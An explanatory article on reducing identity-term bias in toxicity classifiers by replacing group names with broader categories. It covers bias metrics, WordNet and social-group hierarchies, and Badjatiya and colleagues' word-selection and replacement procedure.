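# Replacing specific group names with broader categories to reduce bias in text classifiers

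## How classifiers learn to treat group names as signs of abuse

Text classifiers are programs that sort text into classes such as "abusive" and "acceptable". Those built from collections of abusive comments tend to give harmless remarks high scores for abuse because the remarks name a group that abusive comments often name. Term generalisation is a method for reducing this bias by replacing a specific word with a broader one that covers it. For example, a comment naming Muslims or deaf people becomes a comment about a religious group, or simply about people, so that the classifier doesn't base its score on the particular group.

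The best-studied case is the toxicity classifier, which takes the text of a comment and returns a score between 0 and 1. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make someone leave the discussion. Some websites delete comments that score above a chosen threshold or send them to a human moderator, while others use the scores to sort a queue. The best-known toxicity classifier, Perspective API, comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Perspective API will remain in service until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

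Such a classifier learns from thousands of comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Dixon and colleagues used 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Most later work relies on a larger collection, CivilComments, which comes from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). It holds 1.8 million comments from online forums, and paid raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic".

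For about 450,000 of those comments, raters also recorded which social groups the text refers to. The questions covered five kinds of identity, called identity axes: gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. An identity term is a word or phrase that names a group on one of these axes, such as "women", "Sikh" or "deaf". The raters also caught references that a list of identity terms would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god" for atheists.

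### From a correlation to a bias

Toxic comments name groups more often than other comments do. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) found that 61% of toxic comments (27,963 of 46,035) in the part of CivilComments with identity labels mention at least one group, compared with 40% of the 359,095 non-toxic comments. Both shares are higher than in ordinary online talk because Borkan and colleagues chose some of these comments as likely to mention identities.

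About 16% of comments that name a group are toxic, compared with about 8% of those that name none. Still, five in six comments that name a group are harmless. The rate also varies widely between groups. In the full collection, 8% of comments are toxic, but Borkan and colleagues report 14% for comments that mention women, 21% for those that mention transgender people and 28% for those that mention gay or lesbian people.

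The skew can be far worse for single words. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) found that 868 of the Wikipedia comments contain the word "gay". Raters had marked 57.4% of these toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. The share was 34.4% for "homosexual", 21.6% for "Mexican", and 13.1% for "black", which is not much above the overall rate.

If a model had only the overall rate to go on, its best estimate of the probability that a comment is toxic would be 9.6%. Once it can detect the word "gay", the best estimate for comments containing it rises to 57.4%, about a thirteenfold increase in the odds. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, and relying on the word is an easy way to do that. The roughly 370 harmless comments containing "gay" should counteract this. But Dixon and colleagues argue that when such examples are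 scarce, training does little to make a model use the word's context, even if its design allows it to.

Mislabelling only partly explains why training data link group names with abuse. Some groups do attract more abuse, and an accurate sample of a hostile forum will reflect that. Dataset builders then strengthen the link through the way they collect posts. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, that harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of Twitter, so researchers who want enough abuse to train on often search for it with lists of hateful keywords and inflammatory topics. In a dataset collected this way, a group's name will appear mostly alongside abuse. Annotators' political and religious views also affect the labels, since there is no agreed standard for what counts as toxic. More careful labelling would help with this last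 problem but do little about the others.

A correlation in the data becomes unintended bias when the trained model treats groups differently in a way the task does not call for. Every classifier has an intended bias, so a toxicity model should score toxic comments above others. But it should not score comments about gay men above comments about straight men when the rest of the sentence is the same. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Dixon and colleagues found the same problem with "I am a gay man", and the classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment labelled "She makes me happy to be gay" abusive.

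A skewed dataset does not prove that a given model uses the skew. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested directly whether models use such patterns. A language model rewrote texts to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning relevant to the label, a second model checked the rewrite, and the researchers compared the classifier's scores before and after. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. BERT relied on nine of ten suspect patterns, but RoBERTa relied on only six. Group names affect even recent systems. Wang and Song (2026) found in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* that changing only the group name changes large language models' verdicts on 0.9% to 10.5% of hateful sentence templates, depending on the model.

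### Two kinds of error, and who bears them

A classifier can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a harmless comment that it flags as toxic; a false negative is a toxic comment that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments it flags, and the false negative rate the share of toxic comments it misses. Here are six comments with invented scores:

| Comment | Correct label | Score |
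|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for fixing the link." | harmless | 0.1 |
| "This paragraph needs a source." | harmless | 0.2 |
| "I disagree with the last edit." | harmless | 0.3 |
| "I am a gay man." | harmless | 0.7 |
| "Nobody wants you here." | toxic | 0.6 |
| "You are an idiot." | toxic | 0.9 |

No threshold classifies all six comments correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags one of the four harmless comments, a false positive rate of 25%, and catches both toxic ones. At 0.8, it flags none of the harmless comments but misses the toxic comment "Nobody wants you here", which raises the false negative rate from zero to 50%.

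Because results depend so much on the threshold, researchers often report a measure that doesn't use one. ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Two toxic and four harmless comments make eight pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in every pair except one, where the harmless "I am a gay man" outscores the toxic "Nobody wants you here", so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. A perfect classifier reaches 1.0, and random scores give about 0.5.

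An AUC of 0.875 sounds respectable, even though the one misordered pair involves the only comment that names a group. In a large test set with few such comments, this failure will barely lower the AUC. Measuring the AUC separately for each group does not reliably expose it either. Dixon and colleagues give a made-up example in which a model adds to the score of every comment containing the word "short". The AUC is 0.93 within each group of comments and falls to 0.79 only when the groups are mixed.

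Borkan and colleagues therefore compute an AUC using only harmless comments that name a given group and toxic comments that do not. In the table, this leaves two pairs, one of which is ranked wrongly, so the AUC is 0.5. The drop is smaller but still clear on real comments. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a new classifier on 160,000 CivilComments entries and got an overall AUC of 0.940. With the restricted selection, the AUC fell to 0.76 for comments naming Black people, 0.78 for white people, 0.80 for gay and lesbian people and 0.82 for Muslims, but was still 0.91 for Christians. Each group figure rests on only 129 to 474 test comments, so the second decimal place means little. The low score for white people is still a useful reminder that the bias depends on the kinds of training comments in which a group's name appears,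 and the groups affected need not be those usually considered disadvantaged.

The two errors hurt different people. False positives fall on those who name the group in good faith, and often these are its own members: someone who mentions being gay, or a Muslim describing an attack on a mosque. They also fall on people who answer abuse and repeat its vocabulary in doing so. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found this kind of over-flagging for content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The worst case is hard to believe. Given 400 comments about Jewish people, half of them toxic, Google's service flagged 385, which means that it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. (The test set was partly machine-written, so the rate on ordinary comments may differ.)

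Reliance on group names can also cause false negatives, which leave people exposed to abuse that the system should have caught. A model that has learned to associate abuse with familiar names has less evidence to use when the name is missing or rare. Schäfer and colleagues point to CivilComments entries such as "What a piece of human garbage", which raters marked toxic although it names no group. In the audit, all five services missed much of the hate speech that relied on insinuation, and most of them often missed abuse of disabled people. Sarcasm and coded language are also hard to detect for other reasons, so reliance on group names does not fully explain those misses.

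The harm depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", an effect on people. If a site deletes every comment above a threshold, a model that scores comments containing "gay" too high makes it hard to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same model causes comments containing "gay" to be published sooner and other comments later.

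### Replacing the name with something broader

If the trouble starts with a particular word, one remedy is to take the word away before the classifier gets the text. Term generalisation does this by moving up a hierarchy of concepts. Take the sentence:

- "A Muslim runs the bakery on our street."
- "A member of a religious group runs the bakery on our street."
- "A person runs the bakery on our street."

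The first version names the group. The second keeps the identity axis, religion, but removes which religion it is. The third removes the axis too, and because "person" appears in all sorts of comments, the word doesn't even show that the writer named a group.

Two other corrections also change the text. Masking replaces every identity term with the same uninformative token, so the classifier can still detect that a group was named, but not which one. Identity swapping replaces a group name with an equally specific one, such as "Muslim" with "Sikh", usually to train the model on both versions or to test whether its score changes.

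Choosing how broad the replacement should be is the hard part. If a single term replaced "gay", "homosexual", "Mexican", "blind" and "black", about 30% of the comments containing it would be toxic, based on Zhang and colleagues' counts and ignoring any overlap. That is much lower than the 57.4% for "gay", but more than twice the 13.1% for "black". A word as common as "person" would dilute the association further, because it also appears in comments that never named a group.

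A broader replacement such as "people" would also remove more information. "I hate Muslims" would become "I hate people", which no longer identifies a religious group as the target. The European Union's code of conduct on online hate speech defines the offence by its target, a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. A hate speech classifier may therefore need to recognise that the target is a religious group, even if it should not distinguish one religion from another. Sometimes the specific name also matters. Garg, Perot and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not. A model that cannot tell the two apart will misclassify one of them. Choosing a replacement therefore means deciding which distinctions between groups a model should be unable to detect.

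## Where the broader categories come from

To replace "Muslim" with a broader term, a program needs a hierarchy that records which concepts are broader than others. Each concept is called a node and is linked to a broader one, called its parent. In a small hierarchy, "Sunni" might have the parent "Muslim", which has the parent "religious group", which has the parent "group of people". A node's depth is the number of links between it and the top, so "Sunni" has a depth of three and "Muslim" has a depth of two.

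Some nodes in the hierarchy have several parents. For example, "nun" fits under both "woman" and "member of a religious order". Replacing "nun" with "woman" keeps the gender but drops the religion, while "member of a religious order" keeps the religion but drops the gender. The hierarchy allows both, so the developer needs a rule for choosing.

Developers can take the broader categories from a general-purpose hierarchy, which covers most of the vocabulary but was not designed for this task, or from a smaller one built around social groups.

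### WordNet's senses and parents

The usual general-purpose source of broader categories is WordNet, a lexical database of English that began at Princeton University. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into sets called synsets, and links each noun synset to its hypernyms, the synsets with a broader meaning. A word with several meanings, or senses, appears in several synsets, so a program has to work out which sense a comment uses before it can look up a hypernym.

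In Open English Wordnet (2024), an open-source continuation of the Princeton database, the noun "gay" shares a synset with "homosexual", directly under "person". The adjective, as in "a gay teacher", belongs to a synset with no hypernym, only a link to the similar adjective "homosexual". A program can still reach "person" through another link, which connects the adjective "gay" to the noun. The adjective "queer" links directly to only one noun, "queerness", rather than to a noun for a person.

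Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, used WordNet to replace words that a hate speech classifier had wrongly learned to treat as signs of hate. They list the replacements their program found for eight words, seven of which appear below. The generalisation level is how many steps up WordNet's hierarchy the search starts, with level 0 starting at the word's own synonyms. The program skips any term that never occurs in the training comments, which is one reason the same replacement can appear at several levels.

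| Original | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sikh | disciple | disciple | follower | person |
| Muslim | person | person | person | cause |
| Latino | inhabitant | inhabitant | inhabitant | person |
| deaf | deaf | people | group | abstraction |
| gay | homosexual | person | cause | entity |
| straight | homosexual | person | cause | collection |
| queer | (a slur) | homosexual | homosexual | person |

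No level gives all seven words the same replacement. Level 1 comes closest, with "person" or "people" for four of them, but it replaces "Sikh" with "disciple". A classifier trained on these replacements could still distinguish comments about Sikhs from comments about Muslims, and could learn to associate "disciple", rather than "Sikh", with abuse. By level 3, "Sikh" has become "person", but "Muslim" has become the broader "cause". At levels 4 and 5, almost all the replacements are "cause", "entity" or "object".

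The odd step from "person" to "cause" occurs because WordNet gives "person" two parent synsets, one for living things and one for anything that can bring about an effect, and "cause" belongs to the second. This makes some sense in a general classification of nouns, but using "cause" as a replacement produces useless sentences such as "a cause runs the bakery on our street".

Badjatiya and colleagues write that "Hindu" needs three steps of generalisation where "Muslim" needs two, and they call for a method that adjusts the number of steps to the word. The number of steps reflects how finely WordNet's editors divided that part of the vocabulary rather than how specific a group is, so a rule such as "go up two steps" treats religions differently for no good reason.

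Replacing "straight" with "homosexual" is plainly wrong, because "homosexual" is the opposite of "straight", not a broader term for it. The replacement still serves the method's narrow aim, because the classifier cannot tell "gay" and "straight" apart if both become "homosexual". But "homosexual" appeared disproportionately in toxic comments in Zhang and colleagues' data, so harmless remarks about straight people could start to get higher toxicity scores.

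### Slurs and missing words

The error with "queer" comes from the database. Even in the 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet, the noun "queer" shares a synset with ten insults, defined as "offensive term for a homosexual man". A program that treats the members of a synset as interchangeable can replace a harmless self-description with a slur.

That entry records a real use of the word, but not the only one. *WinoQueer* (2023), a test of anti-LGBTQ+ bias in language models, treats "queer" as a broad term covering both sexuality and gender. In that sense "queer" belongs above "gay" and "transgender", while WordNet places it below "homosexual". *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) has a separate category, "reclaimed", for once-derogatory words that the community now uses in an empowering way. A parent link relates only meanings, so it can't express how a word's use depends on the speaker.

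In 2009, the builders of ImageNet, a large image collection organised by WordNet's synsets, tried to filter out slurs by removing every synset whose definition contained a label such as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), the filter missed some offensive synsets and others that contained offensive synonyms. A filter that checks only definitions would keep the synset for the noun "gay", because its definition is neutral, even though one of its four members is a clipped form of "homosexual" that people often use as an insult. The same filter would remove the synset for the noun "queer", but that noun would then have no parent.

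For many other words, WordNet has no broader categories to filter. In *An Analysis of WordNet's Coverage of Gender Identity*, Hicks, Rutherford and colleagues (2016) compiled words for gender identity from Twitter and a large survey of transgender people in the United States. They grouped spelling variants together and looked up each group in WordNet 3.0. Only 39% had a relevant synset. Another 28% were compounds for which WordNet covered only some of the words, and 33% had no entry. The missing words included "agender" and "cisgender", which describes someone who is not transgender. The synsets for "gender" itself were tied to biology and reproduction, and none covered gender as a social role.

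The 39% figure is also generous for this purpose, because Hicks and colleagues did not check whether the definitions matched what people meant by the words, and a synset can exist without having a useful parent. They suggested that survey answers could help establish the missing links. For example, if most people who identify strongly as transgender also identify strongly as genderqueer, but not the other way round, "genderqueer" might be a hypernym of "transgender". This would let the people concerned influence the hierarchy, but the inference is shaky. The same reasoning would suggest "tall person" as a broader term for "professional basketball player", which is an odd choice, because most professional basketball players are tall and most tall people are not professional basketball players.

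Editors have since repaired part of the database. In *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet*, McCrae, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added 317 synsets and changed the definitions or links of more than 400 others. They gave "actress", whose only parent had been "actor", a second parent, "woman". "Policeman" used to share a synset with "police officer", which made "policewoman" a kind of policeman. The two gendered words now have separate synsets under "police officer".

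These changes required decisions that a dictionary could not settle. "Actor" once referred only to men, but many people now use it for anyone who acts. McCrae and colleagues generally treated words ending in "-er" or "-or" as neutral, but made an exception for "schoolmaster". When a gendered word had no obvious counterpart, they used text collections and their own sense of the language to decide whether one existed. They added "trophy husband" but did not invent a male version of "slovenly woman", and they deleted most terms of that sort.

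The repairs also make term generalisation less predictable. Replacing "actress" with "actor" now removes the gender, while replacing it with "woman" removes the profession. Badjatiya and colleagues chose at random when there were several broader terms, and under such a rule two comments about actresses could lose different information. The result also depends on the edition. Open English Wordnet is released in the same file format as Princeton's version, so the same program can produce different replacements if a developer switches between them. Open English Wordnet's *Downloads* page lists a newer edition from December 31, 2025, which moves proper nouns to a separate resource.

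### Hierarchies built around social groups

A hierarchy made specifically for social groups can avoid the uneven depths. Schäfer and colleagues built one from the identity labels in CivilComments. They sorted its 24 labels into five classes, one for each identity axis, and placed a single yes/no label above these for whether a comment mentions any group:

| Class | Specific labels |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, transgender, other |
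| Sexual orientation | heterosexual, homosexual (gay or lesbian), bisexual, other |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, white, Asian, Latino, other |
| Disability | physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other |

Every specific label is one step below its class and two steps below the top of the hierarchy. "Hindu" and "Muslim" now reach "religion" in the same number of steps, and "straight" cannot be replaced with "homosexual". The hierarchy is also small enough for a person to check every link.

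The labels are coarse. Sikhs, for example, fall under "other religion", along with every other faith not on the list. Atheists count as a religious group, which is convenient for sorting comments but would produce a false statement if a program replaced "an atheist" with "a member of a religious group". Each label also applies to a whole comment, so it doesn't show which word names the group. This works for Schäfer and colleagues, who use the labels to change what a classifier learns internally, but rewriting the text also requires a list of words that name groups.

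In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) describe TIDAL, a Google lexicon of 15,123 English terms for social groups. They started from sources such as United Nations population tables, lists of religions and ethnic groups, and glossaries from two LGBTQ organisations. Language experts and software then added plurals, common misspellings and other variants. About two-thirds of the entries combine a base word with a word for people, as in "trans folks", so there are far fewer distinct base words. The paper gives three different counts of these, between 1,277 and 1,565.

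TIDAL's coverage is also uneven. About 91% of its entries concern race, nationality or ethnicity, while 355 concern religion and 1,046 fall under the category for sexual orientation and gender. It has no category for disability, so a program using TIDAL alone could not replace "deaf" with a broader category.

Each TIDAL entry records which group a term refers to, whether it is neutral or pejorative, and whether it also has a meaning unrelated to identity. The entry for "trans" gives the subgroup "Transgender", which falls under "GenderIdentity" and then under the category for sexual orientation and gender. This hierarchy is short, and its upper levels are database labels, so a developer would have to write the phrases that go into the comment, such as "a person of a particular gender identity". TIDAL also allows a term to be both neutral and pejorative, as 124 entries are, which suits a word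 like "queer" better than listing it among slurs.

The top categories also reflect choices. Klu and Sethi merged race, nationality and ethnicity because the boundaries between them vary by culture. "Mexican" and "Black" therefore have the same parent category. If a content policy treats attacks on nationality differently from attacks on race, replacing both terms with that parent will erase the distinction.

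The DE-BIAS vocabulary looks at first like another source of broader categories, because the Publications Office of the EU lists it as a thesaurus, which it defines as a vocabulary with a hierarchy of broader and narrower terms. It covers 687 contentious terms in English, German, Dutch, French and Italian, and is meant for finding outdated or offensive descriptions in museum and archive catalogues. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the vocabulary's makers consulted more than 170 sources and held 12 workshops with over 60 people from affected communities and their allies.

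DE-BIAS has no such hierarchy. Rose and Isaac state in *The DE-BIAS Vocabulary and Knowledge Graph* that it uses no broader or narrower links between concepts. Each term links to one of 530 "issues" that explain why it is contentious, and often to suggested alternatives. Each issue has one or more categories of bias, which could serve as rough broader categories. But one of the project's main themes, "migration and colonial past", is a subject rather than a kind of person, so it could not replace a group name.

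The advice in DE-BIAS also conflicts with term generalisation. One of the notes for cataloguers reads, "Be as specific as you can instead of using generalising terms". Several workshop participants wanted contentious words explained rather than replaced or masked, because removing them would hide past discrimination. Museum catalogues and comment filters have different purposes, and replacing a word only in a classifier's input doesn't remove it from the public record. Still, DE-BIAS is more useful as a guide to which words need care than as a source of broader ones. It keeps a separate list for each language. "Queer" is in the English list but not the Italian one, because the word entered Italian with only its positive meaning.

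### Choosing a parent

People often disagree about which category a term belongs to. Klu and Sethi asked annotators to pick out the identity terms in 337 comments and assign each to one of TIDAL's three categories. The annotators agreed about 40% of the time when working unaided, and 76% of the time when they saw labels suggested by software based on the lexicon. The sample deliberately included comments that different versions of the software handled differently, so ordinary comments may be easier to label. Agreement may also have risen because annotators simply accepted the suggestions, in which case the people who compiled the lexicon had already decided where the terms belonged.

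"Jewish" can refer to a religion, an ethnicity or both. CivilComments puts it under religion only, as do Klu and Sethi's instructions to annotators. DE-BIAS held its workshops with Jewish communities under the heading "ethno-religious identity". With the CivilComments classes, a "Jewish atheist" would belong to two religious groups, and a remark about someone's Jewish grandparents would become a remark about faith even if none of them practised Judaism. Putting the word under ethnicity only would misclassify a comment about Jewish prayer. A hierarchy could place "Jewish" under both categories and use context to choose between them, or it could add a category for groups that are both. Either would be more accurate, but someone would have to decide which groups qualify, including whether Sikhs do.

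The difficulty with "black" is telling whether it names a group. In "a black car" the word is a colour, and replacing it with "of a racial group" would produce nonsense. Such uses may also help explain why Zhang and colleagues found that comments containing "black" had a toxicity rate only slightly above average.

Klu and Sethi's software deals with this by checking the noun that the word describes, so it keeps "black" in "black man" but rejects it in "black car". To recognise nouns for people, it uses either a word list or WordNet, where it compares the noun's similarity to "person" and "thing". In a test on CivilComments, plain word matching wrongly marked 4,079 comments as mentioning race, nationality or ethnicity, and missed 32 that did. Adding the check with the word list cut the wrong marks to 2,764 but raised the misses to 586. The check is likely to miss phrases such as "Black culture"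 and "Black neighbourhoods", which refer to a group without a noun for a person. In term generalisation, each miss leaves the group name in the comment, where it can still affect the classifier's output.

"Black women" identifies one group by both race and gender. Replacing the phrase with "women" removes the race, "Black people" removes the gender, and "people" removes both. A program that handles the two words separately might produce "racial-group people", which is clumsy and treats the phrase as if it were about two groups. The CivilComments labels have a related weakness, because they list the groups mentioned in a comment but not whether the terms describe the same people. Schäfer and colleagues give two examples. In "Old white men ARE the swamp", "white" and "men" describe the same people, but in "Never hire a Muslim, a Black person or a female...ever!", "Black" and "female" need not.

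Sometimes a word combines two axes. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) notes that stereotypes about lesbians and gay men concern both gender and sexual orientation. Yet CivilComments has one label for "homosexual, gay or lesbian", under sexual orientation, so replacing "lesbian" with the broader category drops the fact that the person is a woman. Hicks and colleagues found that transgender people who were asked about their gender also described themselves with words for sexual orientation. A developer can give "lesbian" two parent categories, as McCrae and colleagues did for "actress", but must still decide whether a comment about lesbians should become one about women, sexual orientation, or people in general.

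## Finding the words, climbing the hierarchy and replacing them

A hierarchy records what lies above "Sikh" or "gay", but a developer still has to decide which words to replace and how far up to go. Badjatiya and colleagues treat these as two stages. Stage one looks for bias-sensitive words, meaning words whose mere presence moves a classifier's prediction more than it should. Stage two replaces each of them with something less specific. They trained their classifiers on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and, separately, on 19,881 tweets, all labelled hateful or neutral. In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

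1. Train a classifier on the original comments.
2. List the words that seem to have too much influence on it.
3. Take obviously hateful words off the list with the help of a dictionary of abuse, because a classifier should react to those.
4. Find a replacement for each remaining word.
5. Rewrite the comments and train a new classifier on them.

### Choosing the words

The simplest method is to write the list by hand. Dixon and colleagues compiled 50 terms after checking which ones appeared disproportionately in toxic comments, and Badjatiya and colleagues reuse their list. It covers sexual orientation, gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, age and disability. A person can inspect the reason for each entry, but the list has obvious gaps. It includes "Sikh" and "Taoist" but not "Hindu", and "female" but not "women". It also spells "millennial" with one "n", so exact matching would miss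 the correct spelling.

A developer can check whether a classifier relies on the words on such a list by removing them from the training data and seeing how its results change. Kennedy and colleagues did this with group names and simple hate speech classifiers, according to a survey by Garg and colleagues. Classifiers trained without the names wrongly flagged fewer New York Times articles that mention those groups, but they also did worse on the hate speech test. The original classifiers had therefore relied on the names, which improved their results on the posts but caused some of the false flags on news articles.

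Badjatiya and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't depend on somebody thinking of the right words, so they propose two automatic rules. The count rule uses only the training data. It starts from three numbers for each word *w*:

- tf(*w*), how many times the word occurs in total
- df⁺(*w*), how many hateful comments contain it
- df⁻(*w*), how many neutral comments contain it

The rule keeps a word if tf(*w*) is above a chosen cutoff and df⁺(*w*) is greater than df⁻(*w*). It then ranks these words by the total number of comments containing them, and breaks ties by the share of those comments that are hateful.

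The prediction rule uses the trained classifier instead. It submits a text consisting of the single word *w* and takes the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class other than the neutral one:

score(*w*) = max p(*c* | *w*), over all classes *c* except neutral

A word counts as bias-sensitive if its score reaches a threshold, usually close to 0.5 when there are two classes. For example, a classifier that rates the one-word text "muslims" 81% likely to be hateful gives that word a score of 0.81.

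Here are both rules applied to six words with invented numbers, using a cutoff of 10 occurrences and a threshold of 0.5:

| Word | Occurrences | Hateful comments | Neutral comments | Rank by count rule | One-word score | Rank by prediction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 60 | 540 | – | 0.08 | – |
| get | 130 | 70 | 50 | 1 | 0.35 | – |
| nerd | 42 | 36 | 4 | 2 | 0.77 | 2 |
| gay | 45 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 0.81 | 1 |
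| Muslim | 50 | 18 | 27 | – | 0.64 | 3 |
| Sikh | 6 | 4 | 1 | – | 0.52 | 4 |

The count rule drops "the" and "Muslim" because most comments containing them are neutral, and "Sikh" because it is too rare. "Get" ranks first because it is common. "Nerd" and "gay" each appear in 40 comments, but the tie-break ranks "nerd" higher because 90% of its comments are hateful, compared with 60% for "gay". The prediction rule leaves out "get", which this classifier doesn't treat as a sign of hate, but selects "Muslim" and "Sikh".

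The prediction rule needs no training data, so it also works on a commercial service that only returns scores. However, it tests each word alone, which is not how people use words. Garg and colleagues suspect that one-word texts are an unreliable measure of bias in classifiers that use context, because their scores also depend on the surrounding words and the length of the text. With more than two classes, taking the maximum can also understate how strongly a classifier associates a word with hate. If a classifier gives a word 0.35 for racism, 0.35 for sexism and 0.30 for neutral, the word's score is 0.35, although the two hateful classes add up to 0.70.

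The count rule has a different weakness. It does not account for how common hateful comments are overall. In Zhang and colleagues' Wikipedia data, "gay" passes because more than half of the comments containing it are toxic. "Homosexual" fails at 34.4%, even though that is 3.6 times the overall rate. The Twitter collection has the opposite problem. Badjatiya and colleagues merged its "hateful" and "offensive" labels, which puts more than four in five tweets in the hateful class, so an ordinary word will pass unless it appears disproportionately in non-hateful tweets.

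Local mutual information, which Garg and colleagues mention as another way to find words tied to toxic labels, adjusts for how common each class is. It multiplies how often a word and a class occur together by the logarithm of p(class | word) / p(class). If comments containing a word are toxic at the overall rate, the word gets a value of zero, because the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. "Homosexual" gets a positive value because comments containing it are toxic more often than the overall rate.

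### What the automatic rules find

The two rules mostly return words that don't name a group. On the Wikipedia comments, the count rule's top words include "get", "nerd", "mom", "basement" and "donkey", and the prediction rule's include "gotta", "righteous", "kitten" and "snake". On Twitter, the count rule returns "lol", "my" and "yeah", and the prediction rule returns "feelin", "goodnight" and "cryin". Of the 41 words Badjatiya and colleagues print across the four lists, only "girl" and "jew" plainly name groups, though "mom", "dude" and "boi" suggest gender.

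This follows from how they define the problem, which includes any word that a classifier wrongly ties to hate, whatever it refers to. One of their classifiers gave "my house is dirty" a score of 0.86 and "i gotta go" a score of 0.71, because "dirty" and "gotta" appeared mostly in hateful training examples. It scored "kat is a woman" at 0.63 and "alice is a woman" at 0.23. It had also learned to associate a particular username with hate, after seeing it in 17 training tweets, 13 of them hateful. A list of group names would miss all of these errors.

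Some of the odd-looking words may point to a bias against a group. Spellings such as "yall", "gotta" and "tryin" are common in informal writing, and particularly in African American English. Garg and colleagues report tests on five Twitter datasets in which classifiers were more likely to label tweets toxic if their language resembled that of Black users. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers took group names into account, so a correction limited to group names would not remove all of it.

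The drawback is that the procedure also selects words that a classifier has some reason to react to. "Nerd" and "donkey" are often insults, but the dictionary of abuse evidently did not cover them, or "pissed", which the prediction rule also returned. When Garg and colleagues reran the method on a different Twitter dataset, the words to be replaced included "muslim", "christian" and "woman", but also "terrorist", "liar", "hate" and "hatred". Replacing the last four with something vague removes part of the evidence that a tweet is hateful.

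The lists may also be unstable. For each list, Badjatiya and colleagues report how far the original classifier's one-word scores lie from 0.5 on average, and how much of that distance is above 0.5. These two figures give the average score. For the Wikipedia comments, it is about 0.41 for the hand-made list, 0.49 for the count rule's words and 0.39 for the prediction rule's words. An average of 0.39 is strange because the prediction rule is supposed to select words that score near or above 0.5. The most likely explanation is that one-word scores change a lot from one training run to the next. Badjatiya and colleagues average their results over ten runs because of high variance, and a word such as "kitten" could easily score high in one run and low in another. A developer could guard against this by keeping only the words that pass in several runs.

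On Twitter, the average is 0.94 for the count rule's words and 0.76 for the prediction rule's. Here the classifier seems to treat almost any isolated slang word as hateful, as one would expect after training on mostly hateful and offensive tweets.

Under the count rule, a word should qualify only if it appears in more hateful comments than neutral ones. "Get" heads the Wikipedia list, even though about nine in ten comments in that collection are neutral. Such an ordinary word seems unlikely to meet the condition, so the program may have differed from the published rule, perhaps by comparing the share of comments in each class that contain the word instead of the counts.

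### Climbing to a replacement

Stage two uses WordNet to find a broader term for each word on the list. The search takes the word, a generalisation level *n* and the vocabulary of the training comments. A reader could implement it like this:

1. Look the word up in WordNet. If it isn't there, correct its spelling and try again.
2. Collect the synsets that contain the word.
3. Move up to the parents of those synsets, and repeat until the search has climbed *n* levels.
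4. Go through the members of each synset at this height. Return the first one that occurs in the training vocabulary.
5. If there is none, move up one more level and repeat step 4. If there is nothing further up, leave the word unchanged.

Steps 4 and 5 are a breadth-first search, in which the program checks every synset at one height before going higher. It therefore finds the closest usable term at or above the starting level. Badjatiya and colleagues added the spelling correction because many words in casual writing, especially on Twitter, are not in WordNet.

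The table shows which synsets the links reach from "Sikh" and from the noun "gay". A semicolon separates different synsets at the same height.

| Level | From "Sikh" | From "gay" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sikh | homosexual, gay |
| 1 | disciple, adherent | person, individual, someone |
| 2 | follower | cause; organism, being |
| 3 | person, individual, someone | physical entity; living thing |
| 4 | cause; organism, being | entity; whole, unit |
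| 5 | physical entity; living thing | object |

These links explain the repeated replacements in Badjatiya and colleagues' list. "Sikh" has no synonyms, so at level 0 the program climbed one level and returned "disciple", the same word it returned at level 1.

For "gay", the terms at level 3 are "physical entity" and "living thing". A program that works with single words cannot use either, so it climbs again and returns "entity", which is why "gay" has the same replacement at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the links lead to "object". For "Sikh", level 4 has "cause" or "being", and level 5 has only the two-word terms, so a search from there should also end at "entity".

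A developer who wants both words to become "person" could set a separate level for each or make the search stop at "person".

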